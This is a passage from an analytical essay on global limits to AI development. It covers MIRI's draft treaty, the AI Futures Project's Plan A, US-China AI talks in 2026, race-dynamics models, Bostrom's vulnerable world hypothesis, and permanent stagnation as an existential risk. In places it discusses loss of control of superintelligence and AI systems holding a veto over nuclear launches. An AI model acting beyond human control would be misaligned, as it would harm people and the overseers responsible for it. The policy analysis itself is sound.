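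The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not give researchers enough time to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

### No country outside

The treaty would start with the United States and China and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

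Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join, and could impose sanctions on them. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt its projects. The draft is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. According to the draft's commentary, a similar failure with superintelligence must not happen even once.

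This harmonized regime would leave unusually few ways to avoid its rules, compared with the arrangements considered earlier. Researchers who moved abroad would face the same rules, and investors could not avoid inspectors by funding a large data centre in another country. Most harmonized regimes still let people study a technology they cannot use, but this one would also make some of the research illegal. The 1971 drug convention, for example, lets each government license its own research, whereas under the MIRI draft no country could raise the limit on training by itself.

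The draft would not stop a country from licensing a new reactor, crop or medicine, so inventors in other fields who were blocked in one country could still turn to another. Even so, a long freeze on AI might prevent more innovation than earlier bans on single technologies, because advanced AI could speed up research in almost every field. People could still invent at the rate they do now, but they would miss any faster progress that AI might have made possible.

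The draft may already be harder to carry out than when MIRI published it, because AI agents have since taken over much of the work of programming. It is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and its rules apply mainly to training. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already trained a system that could do much of this research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive measures.

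### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to slow AI development rather than freeze it. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it suits them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

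In the scenario, the United States becomes alarmed in the late 2020s and proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments tell the few factories that make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers. They trace older chips through sales records and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

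Companies continue to train new models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. They keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work on making stronger systems safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, that date was chosen partly to keep the story moving, and people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI advises it.

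Alexander shares some of Mokyr's fears about stopping technology. He warns that too much restraint can trap whole civilisations in a pessimism that is almost impossible to escape. Plan A is meant to avoid this by developing AI as fast as safety allows. In the scenario, AI cures diseases, and in some years the economy more than doubles. These results are projections that depend on AI systems nobody has built.

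Growth on this scale would bring more regulation. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150 per cent a year while the other grew by 100 per cent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years and could easily crush it. In the scenario, countries therefore confine growth that depends on AI to special zones under international monitoring. Rules that began with chips would then affect many kinds of new factories and products, so Plan A might leave fewer ways to escape restrictions by moving elsewhere than the MIRI draft would, even though it allows much faster progress.

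Around 2040, governments give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected or party leaders still make everyday policy, but the systems can refuse an order to launch. If these systems acted together, they would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If each country's systems had different values and bargained with the others, as Astral Codex Ten suggests they might, some division would remain.

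*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter also published in July 2026, asks for less than either plan. It calls for the ability to slow AI development, which governments could create without using. Creating it would not close any exits at first. But any system able to slow every developer in the world could also hold them back for longer than planned, so who controlled it would still matter.

### The charge of creating a global authority

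Critics of such plans worry about who would control them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the problem of concentrated power in 2026, and the MIRI text itself gives good grounds for this objection.

Under the draft, an executive council would oversee a technical body that administered the limits. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could invite other countries to its discussions or add them as members, but until it added members, these two governments would have the final say over AI development everywhere. They could deny chips to countries with no vote. They would know where the world's AI chips were and keep track of the people able to do the forbidden research. A government could use the same powers against political opponents or foreign competitors.

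The treaty's definitions would make abuse easier. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. The draft would also treat anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to destroy humanity. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits or widen the research ban for thirty days without the council's approval.

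The council's purpose would also worry anyone persuaded by the fragmentation thesis. Mokyr thought Europe's heretics survived because rulers who disliked one another could not agree on whom to silence. MIRI's researchers think companies are racing towards superintelligence because of a similar failure to cooperate, which the treaty is designed to overcome. If the treaty worked, the two governments best able to offer a refuge from each other's AI rules would be enforcing the same rules.

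Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could be misused for authoritarian ends, but they think the current course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company learned to control a superintelligence, one to ten people might end up with unrivalled economic and military power. A halt would give governments time to prepare for that. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of some nuclear research. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making them transparent and dividing control between countries. The technical body would have only the functions that must be centralised, and each council member would also check compliance through its own intelligence services.

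This reply is stronger against people who would let the race continue than against those who accept that AI needs strict regulation but want more than two governments to control it. Dividing control between rivals offers some protection, since China would probably veto a measure designed to help only the United States, but it protects a third country much less when the two agree.

Plan A relies less on a central institution. American and Chinese inspectors audit each other's data centres, and private companies continue to build the models. The arrangement has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces, but have almost no vote. Astral Codex Ten describes including them as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country on its own could do much with AI. The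 post also argues that a very long slowdown might require authoritarian measures to stop chips and algorithms from improving, which is one reason Plan A is designed to finish within a few decades.

Critics can reasonably object that the plan avoids its hardest problem by assuming the United States has a wise government. A real president might use the inspections to favour American companies, or refuse to raise the ceiling before an election. In the scenario, politics is wise because trustworthy AI advisers help voters and politicians foresee the results of their choices. Alexander admits that readers might understandably doubt this.

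### Could the pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raised another objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Activists and some scientists were calling for a short halt to the training of the most powerful models. Barnett pointed out that some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA did, while others become lasting bans, like the one on human cloning. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do harm, but thought an indefinite one probably would, because it would delay the benefits of AI and might require a powerful worldwide authority to enforce it as computers improved.

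No such pause followed, so nobody has tested Barnett's prediction. He feared that a short pause might accidentally become a long one, whereas MIRI now proposes a long halt. Its draft names possible conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open to debate.

Once a limit was in place, the council's voting rule would make it hard to loosen. In the earlier example, the United States and China each had a 50 per cent chance of blocking a line of research, so the chance of it stopping everywhere was 25 per cent. If both had to agree before anyone could proceed, that chance would be 75 per cent. If five council members had to agree, it would be 97 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but requiring more countries to agree would also make a block more likely at other values. Plan A has the same weakness, because both countries must agree each time they raise the ceiling.

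Astral Codex Ten raises the opposite concern, that the agreement would collapse too soon. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a pause ended before anyone had learned to make superintelligence safe, the race to build it would start again.

Earlier bans give some support to both the fear that a limit on AI would collapse early and the fear that it would be too hard to remove. Advanced AI would be extremely valuable to armed forces, which makes an early collapse more likely while the United States and China distrust each other. But if the limit survived its first decade or two and more countries with vetoes joined, it could become very difficult to lift, as the whaling moratorium did.

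Unlike the Asilomar rules, the MIRI draft would also make it harder to get the evidence that might justify loosening its restrictions. A ban on building more capable AI would prevent researchers from testing their safety methods on it. They could still study existing models and work on theory, but they might not be able to show that a method works on a more powerful system until someone was allowed to build one. Plan A handles this problem better, because researchers would test their methods on stronger models each time the capability limit rose.

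### Diplomacy in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. The heads of some competing companies also spoke in favour of slowing down, but the US and Chinese governments rejected the idea.

The two governments were willing to talk about narrower subjects. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that they held their first dialogue on AI that month, during trade talks in the United States. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds that they would also create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*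 (2026) recalls that Trump told reporters at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, set out his expectations for the dialogue on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. Such an exchange might make their safety tests more similar, but neither country would have to stop training a model that failed one.

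Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

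The main result Bessent announced afterwards was that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would not limit how capable an AI system could become.

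The United States and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both require the two countries to manage the chip supply together, but the United States was using its control over that supply to hold China back.

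A joint limit could still become possible after a serious accident or a sudden advance. MIRI's proposal allows for this by starting with small steps, such as greater transparency, and adding restrictions as political support grows. An incident channel would fit that approach, but it would also help governments that do not intend to go further.

### The exit that exists now

Because there is no joint limit, developers and users can avoid one country's rule by going elsewhere. The American order of June 2026, for example, did not apply to models from Chinese companies. Many of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A government that forbids further releases still cannot easily recover the copies people already have.

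Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. For most purposes, someone who lost access to American models would be set back by less than a year.

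It is harder to escape limits on building new frontier models, because building them requires large numbers of advanced chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. As Chinese chips improve, American export controls will have less influence over what China can build.

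If the United States and China agreed on a limit, a third country that wanted to ignore it would need to build its own chip industry, probably under sanctions. Nearly all the factories able to make advanced AI chips are in those two countries or in places that Astral Codex Ten describes as closely dependent on one of them. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, already accepts nuclear inspections although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's researchers suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

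## The dangers of competition between states

As supporters of a global limit on AI point out, the least cautious country could decide the outcome for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse". In the earlier example, ten states each had a 90 per cent chance of turning against innovation, so there was about a 65 per cent chance that at least one would permit it. Those odds are welcome if the innovation is a new printing press, but not if it is a machine that could cause human extinction.

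Rivalry adds to the danger because it can push states into arms races and war, reward them for neglecting safety, and spread practices that hardly anyone wanted.

### Arms races and war

Peter the Great welcomed foreign craftsmen because he feared his neighbours, and he was at war with at least one of them for most of his reign. Rulers like him wanted new techniques largely for their armies and navies, so rivalry affects what people invent as well as how much.

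Nuclear physics is an example. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938. The United States had atomic bombs by 1945, but no reactor generated electricity until 1951. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) asks whether humanity has built more nuclear warheads or more nuclear power stations. Today there are about 12,300 warheads and 436 working power reactors. The comparison is crude, since a reactor is much bigger than a warhead, but a world without rival states would have had little use for the warheads.

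An arms race can also start a war if one side expects to fall behind and decides to fight while it can still win. In 1914, some German generals thought that within about three years Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to defeat, so they preferred an early war to a later one.

Rendall and colleagues think a race to build superintelligence could create similar fears. Governments can count each other's missiles, but they cannot easily measure each other's AI, so two countries might each expect to win a war. A government might also worry that a rival's AI could find its nuclear submarines or stop its missiles, and so be tempted to act first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures a nuclear power might take. Rendall and colleagues agree that a country is unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over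 a technology that still seems hypothetical, but they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

Ferguson was more alarmed. In June 2026, he argued that China might soon try to take control of Taiwan and its factories, which make most of the world's advanced chips, before the United States could use its lead in AI for a cyberattack. He thought China might begin just by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Instead, the American and Chinese governments started a dialogue on AI that autumn. Too little time has passed to refute him, but events so far don't support his view that the crisis was closer than most experts assumed.

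### A model of careless development

Competitors race when each develops a dangerous technology faster, or less carefully, than it would if its rivals held back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could happen among teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

The model has n teams. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

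A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much ability matters. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal, and one can overtake the others by being even slightly careless.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

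s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Other formulas apply when teams know their own ability or everyone's. The table gives the results when e is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
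| Every team's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. This does not hold when ability matters much more than it does in the table and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

In the model, knowledge is dangerous because teams can see when carelessness would give them an advantage. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader who knows that the second team is close cuts corners to stay ahead. The risk is lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. This is an argument against governments being open about their AI programmes, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

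Less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster. With two teams and μ at 1, halving enmity (e) cuts that risk from 50 per cent to zero if nobody knows any team's ability, and from 67 to 42 per cent if everyone knows every team's ability.

The model shows that teams can choose a high risk of disaster even though none of them wants one. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it excludes agreements between teams and assumes that precautions always slow development, whereas a developer may find that a more reliable system is also easier to sell.

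The teams in the model can be companies as well as states, so a world government that let five companies compete would still have five teams. Five countries that pooled their research would count as one team. Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Political unity would end the race between the two countries, but not necessarily the one between the companies.

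### When holding back is the best reply

People often compare an AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the comparison may make the situation look more hopeless than it is.

In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise your rival leads. If neither country rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between your country leading and your rival leading.

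Suppose, using invented numbers, that you value a world led by your country at 1, a world led by your rival at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the average value of each outcome to you.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country does best to rush if its rival rushes, but to hold back if its rival holds back, because a 90 per cent chance of a shared world is worth more to it than a 50 per cent chance of leading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each will leave to chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. The situation is stable if both countries hold back or if both rush.

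Trust therefore matters more than it would in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46 per cent chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that announces its rivals are bound to race gives them a reason to race.

The result depends on how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be. If you considered a world led by your rival no better than extinction, and a shared world halfway between that and a world you led, holding back together would be worth 0.45 to you and rushing alone 0.50. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared world is always valued at the halfway point, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until you value your rival's victory at about 11 per cent of your own. Cold War slogans such as "better dead than Red" suggest that some people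 do consider a rival's victory no better than extinction.

Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe will rush regardless of what its rival does, and will not want both to agree to slow down. Carlsmith accepts that such beliefs could make the real situation worse than either game.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead in AI and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China doesn't attack first and the American government really uses the time for safety. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Carlsmith, who calls the idea "burning a lead", points out that the pause can last only as long as the lead. A country six months ahead can pause for about six months, which may not be enough.

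### A treaty without inspectors

Rivalry between states can drive weapons development even after governments have agreed to stop, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the two superpowers and many other countries signed a treaty that banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its work, much of it in institutes that claimed to be doing civilian research. Many of those involved seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

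*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reports that the programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. This would have been especially dangerous after 1980, when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated and countries stopped vaccinating against it.

The programme also neglected safety. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores, reportedly because workers had not replaced a filter. More than 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American and Russian scientists later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

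Rivalry with the United States gave the Soviet government a reason to want these weapons, while secrecy and the lack of a free press made it easier to build them carelessly and hide the results. A world government would have no foreign enemy to use smallpox against, but it might still be secretive, and it might want weapons to use against rebels.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Competition can do harm without any war or accident. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming.

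Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Probably few people would have chosen this way of life for humanity, but a group that refused it risked losing its land.

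Farming was also one of the most important innovations in history. It spread partly through competition between societies, the same pressure that Mokyr says made rulers accept new techniques. This competition favors whatever makes a society stronger, whether or not it improves people's lives.

Assadi's examples about the future are more speculative. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might compete for work until they lost every trait that did not make them more productive. Bostrom has suggested that they might even lose consciousness. Space settlers who kept some resources for other purposes might lose out to those who used everything to spread faster.

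Competition is not always this powerful. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. If countries can keep such restrictions for decades without suffering much for it, competition today may be too weak to force unwanted practices on them. But then it may also be too weak to punish governments that block innovation, and the fragmentation thesis relies on that punishment.

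He thinks this freedom could be temporary. Technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate slightly less efficient societies. If progress stopped while the world was still divided, the most competitive way of life might gradually spread everywhere and then stay. Permanent stagnation could therefore also harm a divided world, though in a different way.

According to Assadi, there are three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that are competitive but harmful, independent states could agree to restrain themselves, or defence could become so much easier than attack that societies could safely ignore their rivals. If humanity survives and keeps control of its AI, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of these happens. For example, if the chance of a world government is 30 per cent, the chance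 of strong coordination if there is no world government is 40 per cent, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 30 per cent, then the minimum is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent.

Strong coordination does not always need a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Rival states have a harder task because they often cannot see what the others are doing.

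### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, Bostrom made a more general case for a stronger authority over states. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have brought benefits, or a mix of benefits and harms, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

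This condition has three parts. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives vary so widely that some would use a weapon even if doing so would greatly harm them. *civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of Bostrom's argument, quotes his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years.

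Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. To save the world's cities, every government would have had to watch its own population closely, and somebody would have had to make sure they all did. Disarmament agreements between governments would not have been enough. In another of his scenarios, two powers could each destroy the other by attacking first. An authority able to restrain both states would help there, but watching individuals would not.

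He concludes that extensive surveillance and effective global governance would protect civilisation against a wide range of dangerous inventions. He does not say that the hypothesis is true, or that governments should create these powers regardless of the risks. The more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to create them, but he accepts that their dangers, including tyranny, are reasons against doing so.

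Critics reply that such a government could raise the total risk. States have killed tens of millions of their own people, and a world state with this much surveillance could become the lasting tyranny that Caplan feared. It would also have reasons to develop some of the technologies Bostrom fears, such as powerful AI to monitor people and advanced weapons to deter rebellion.

The critics also doubt that a world government would use its power well. Governments often subsidise farming and fossil fuels in ways that harm most of their citizens, even though no foreign state forces them to. A world government might have the power to stop countries from endangering one another but fail to use it because of lobbying or bureaucracy.

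Their other main objection is that a government that slowed all research might delay protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could reduce the danger from an engineered virus without worldwide surveillance. Faster progress would not guarantee safety, though, because someone has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The objection is strongest where defences are cheap and quick to distribute, and weakest for a technology such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, which might leave no time to develop a defence.

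Assadi shares the concern about tyranny and suggests that it may be better to promote coordination between states than a world government.

### The case that a world authority would lower extinction risk

In a paper published by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler say they think greater unity would make human extinction much less likely. They define a "world system of governance" as institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, resolve disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, and so would a voluntary union of states as closely connected as the members of the European Union.

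They expect such a system to reduce the risk in several ways. Great powers would be less likely to fight a nuclear war. Without a rival to outcompete, they would also have less reason to develop dangerous weapons carelessly. Countries would find it easier to share vaccines or to trust one another with a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used as a weapon. They could also spend some of their military budgets, which came to $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023, on reducing other risks.

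How much this matters depends on the size of the danger. Toby Ord has estimated a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, the chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 84 per cent. A system that permanently lowered the risk could let humanity survive far longer.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help so much. He argues that a world government would have a stronger incentive to prevent extinction because it would represent everyone, but that the American government already represents about 4 per cent of humanity and the Chinese government 17 per cent. A world government's incentive would be only about twenty times as strong as the American one, which he thinks is too small a difference to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit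 would come mainly from removing the reasons for war and arms races. This is a good answer for nuclear war and biological weapons, but it is less convincing for AI, since companies could keep racing after states had stopped.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer objects that powerful states use international institutions for their own ends, and that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler think modern technology has made the oceans less of an obstacle, but they leave his point about institutions to other scholars. If he is right on that point, a peaceful union may never become strong enough to restrain its largest members.

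Their argument is also incomplete because it covers only extinction. A world government that became a lasting tyranny or stopped all innovation would not count against it as long as people survived. They also treat a loose union and a centralised state as similar because both would prevent war. For innovators the two could be very different, since members of a loose union might keep their own technology laws. But a union that left those laws to its members would do little to stop one of them from building a dangerous AI.

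### When rivals have cooperated

States have sometimes cooperated on safety without any authority above them. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues recall, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each superpower was safer if the other kept control of its arsenal. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to AI, because no country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. They recommend that countries share methods for controlling AI even if they cannot agree to slow down.

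Sharing safety methods may be riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons, however. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably could also make the system a better weapon, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.

The superpowers even worked together against smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States supplied money and experts. The last natural case occurred in 1977. During some of the same years, the Soviet government was developing smallpox as a weapon, so its cooperation on eradication did not prove that it was restrained in weapons development.

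The superpowers also limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty from the 1970s. Ferguson wants the United States and China to do the same for AI. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China has good reason to negotiate now because being behind makes it vulnerable. The Soviet precedent seems to be evidence against this, since a country that is behind may fear that an agreement will keep it behind.

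It is also unclear how much the two countries are racing towards superintelligence, if at all. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea of a race. They add that China could start racing if it came to believe that a race was under way. But public behaviour is limited evidence, as the Soviet weapons programme showed.

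Deterrence has also held so far. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Rendall and colleagues still consider it almost certain that deterrence will fail in the long run. As with the reopening of a closed world, whether it does depends on whether the yearly risk falls towards zero quickly enough, and we can't tell that from the record so far. If the risk had been 3 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would have been only about 10 per cent, so the true risk was probably lower. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 46 per cent.

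## Weighing permanent stagnation against a disaster from racing

Rivals can avoid disaster for decades and still suffer one later, while a world without rivals might stop advancing for good. Choosing between these dangers depends on how likely each one is and how much humanity would lose from it.

### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom puts permanent stagnation in the same category as a disaster from racing. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Besides going extinct, humanity could develop advanced technology and waste it, use it well at first and then ruin its prospects, or survive in permanent stagnation, which Bostrom considers of "comparable seriousness" to extinction.

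Bostrom's idea of stagnation covers any future in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that are physically feasible. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle. Progress might also level off somewhere above today's technology. Mokyr feared this last case, and Bostrom's example of it is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Bostrom had already included a similar category in *Existential Risks* (2002), the "crunch", in which humanity continues but loses its potential to improve itself. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* lists social or governmental pressure against technology among the possible causes.

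Toby Ord's classification of existential catastrophes depends more on what life would be like. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides them into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but locked into a form with "little or no value". According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. In one kind, a totalitarian regime forces the system on people who would prefer something else. In another, everyone dislikes the system but nobody can change it alone. In a third, most people are content.

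A world that stopped innovating under popular safety rules would be closest to the contented kind. It would count as a dystopia only if it lacked most of the value humanity could have achieved, and people disagree about whether it would.

### How much value a stagnant world would keep

Let v be the share of a good future's value that a stagnant world keeps. Bostrom's estimates of how many people might ever live imply that v could be almost zero. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10^16 lives of ordinary length. If their descendants settle the reachable universe, his lower estimate is 10^34 years of human life, or about 10^32 lives of a hundred years each. A world confined to Earth would have about one life for every 10^16 in the larger future.

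This calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it does not matter when people live. Bostrom calls this a simplified version of one kind of moral theory. The calculation also assumes that humanity would otherwise settle space. If people were going to stay on Earth anyway, a stagnant world could contain as many lives as an advanced one, and v would depend on how good those lives were.

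Many people care much more about those already alive than about future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would end the human future. On the view he attributed to most people, extinction is terrible mainly because everyone dies. A comfortable stagnant world would let people alive today go on living much as they do now, so v might be 0.9. They might still lose a lot, since Bostrom thinks mature technology could extend individual lives enormously.

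Other views fall in between. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, sees the human future as a network of shared projects, including science, the arts, a more just society and the lives of people's children. Permanent stagnation would end much of the science but could leave families and literature intact. Under a brutal world dictatorship, however, v could be negative, because a life of lasting misery may be worse than no life at all.

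### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how these judgements affect the case for a global limit on AI. It is only an illustration.

Suppose that racing leads to an existential disaster with probability r0. A global limit lowers this risk to r1 but brings a chance s that, if the world avoids disaster, it falls into permanent stagnation. Count a good future as 1, a disaster as 0 and a stagnant world as v. Racing is then worth 1 − r0 on average. Under the limit, the world avoids disaster with probability 1 − r1, and its future is then worth 1 − s(1 − v) on average. The limit is better if

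(1 − r1)(1 − s(1 − v)) > 1 − r0

Solving for s gives the highest chance of stagnation at which the limit is still worthwhile:

s < (r0 − r1) / ((1 − r1)(1 − v))

If r0 is 10 per cent, r1 is 2 per cent and v is 0.1, the limit is better as long as s is below about 9 per cent. The table gives the break-even value of s for other assumptions, with r1 always at 2 per cent.

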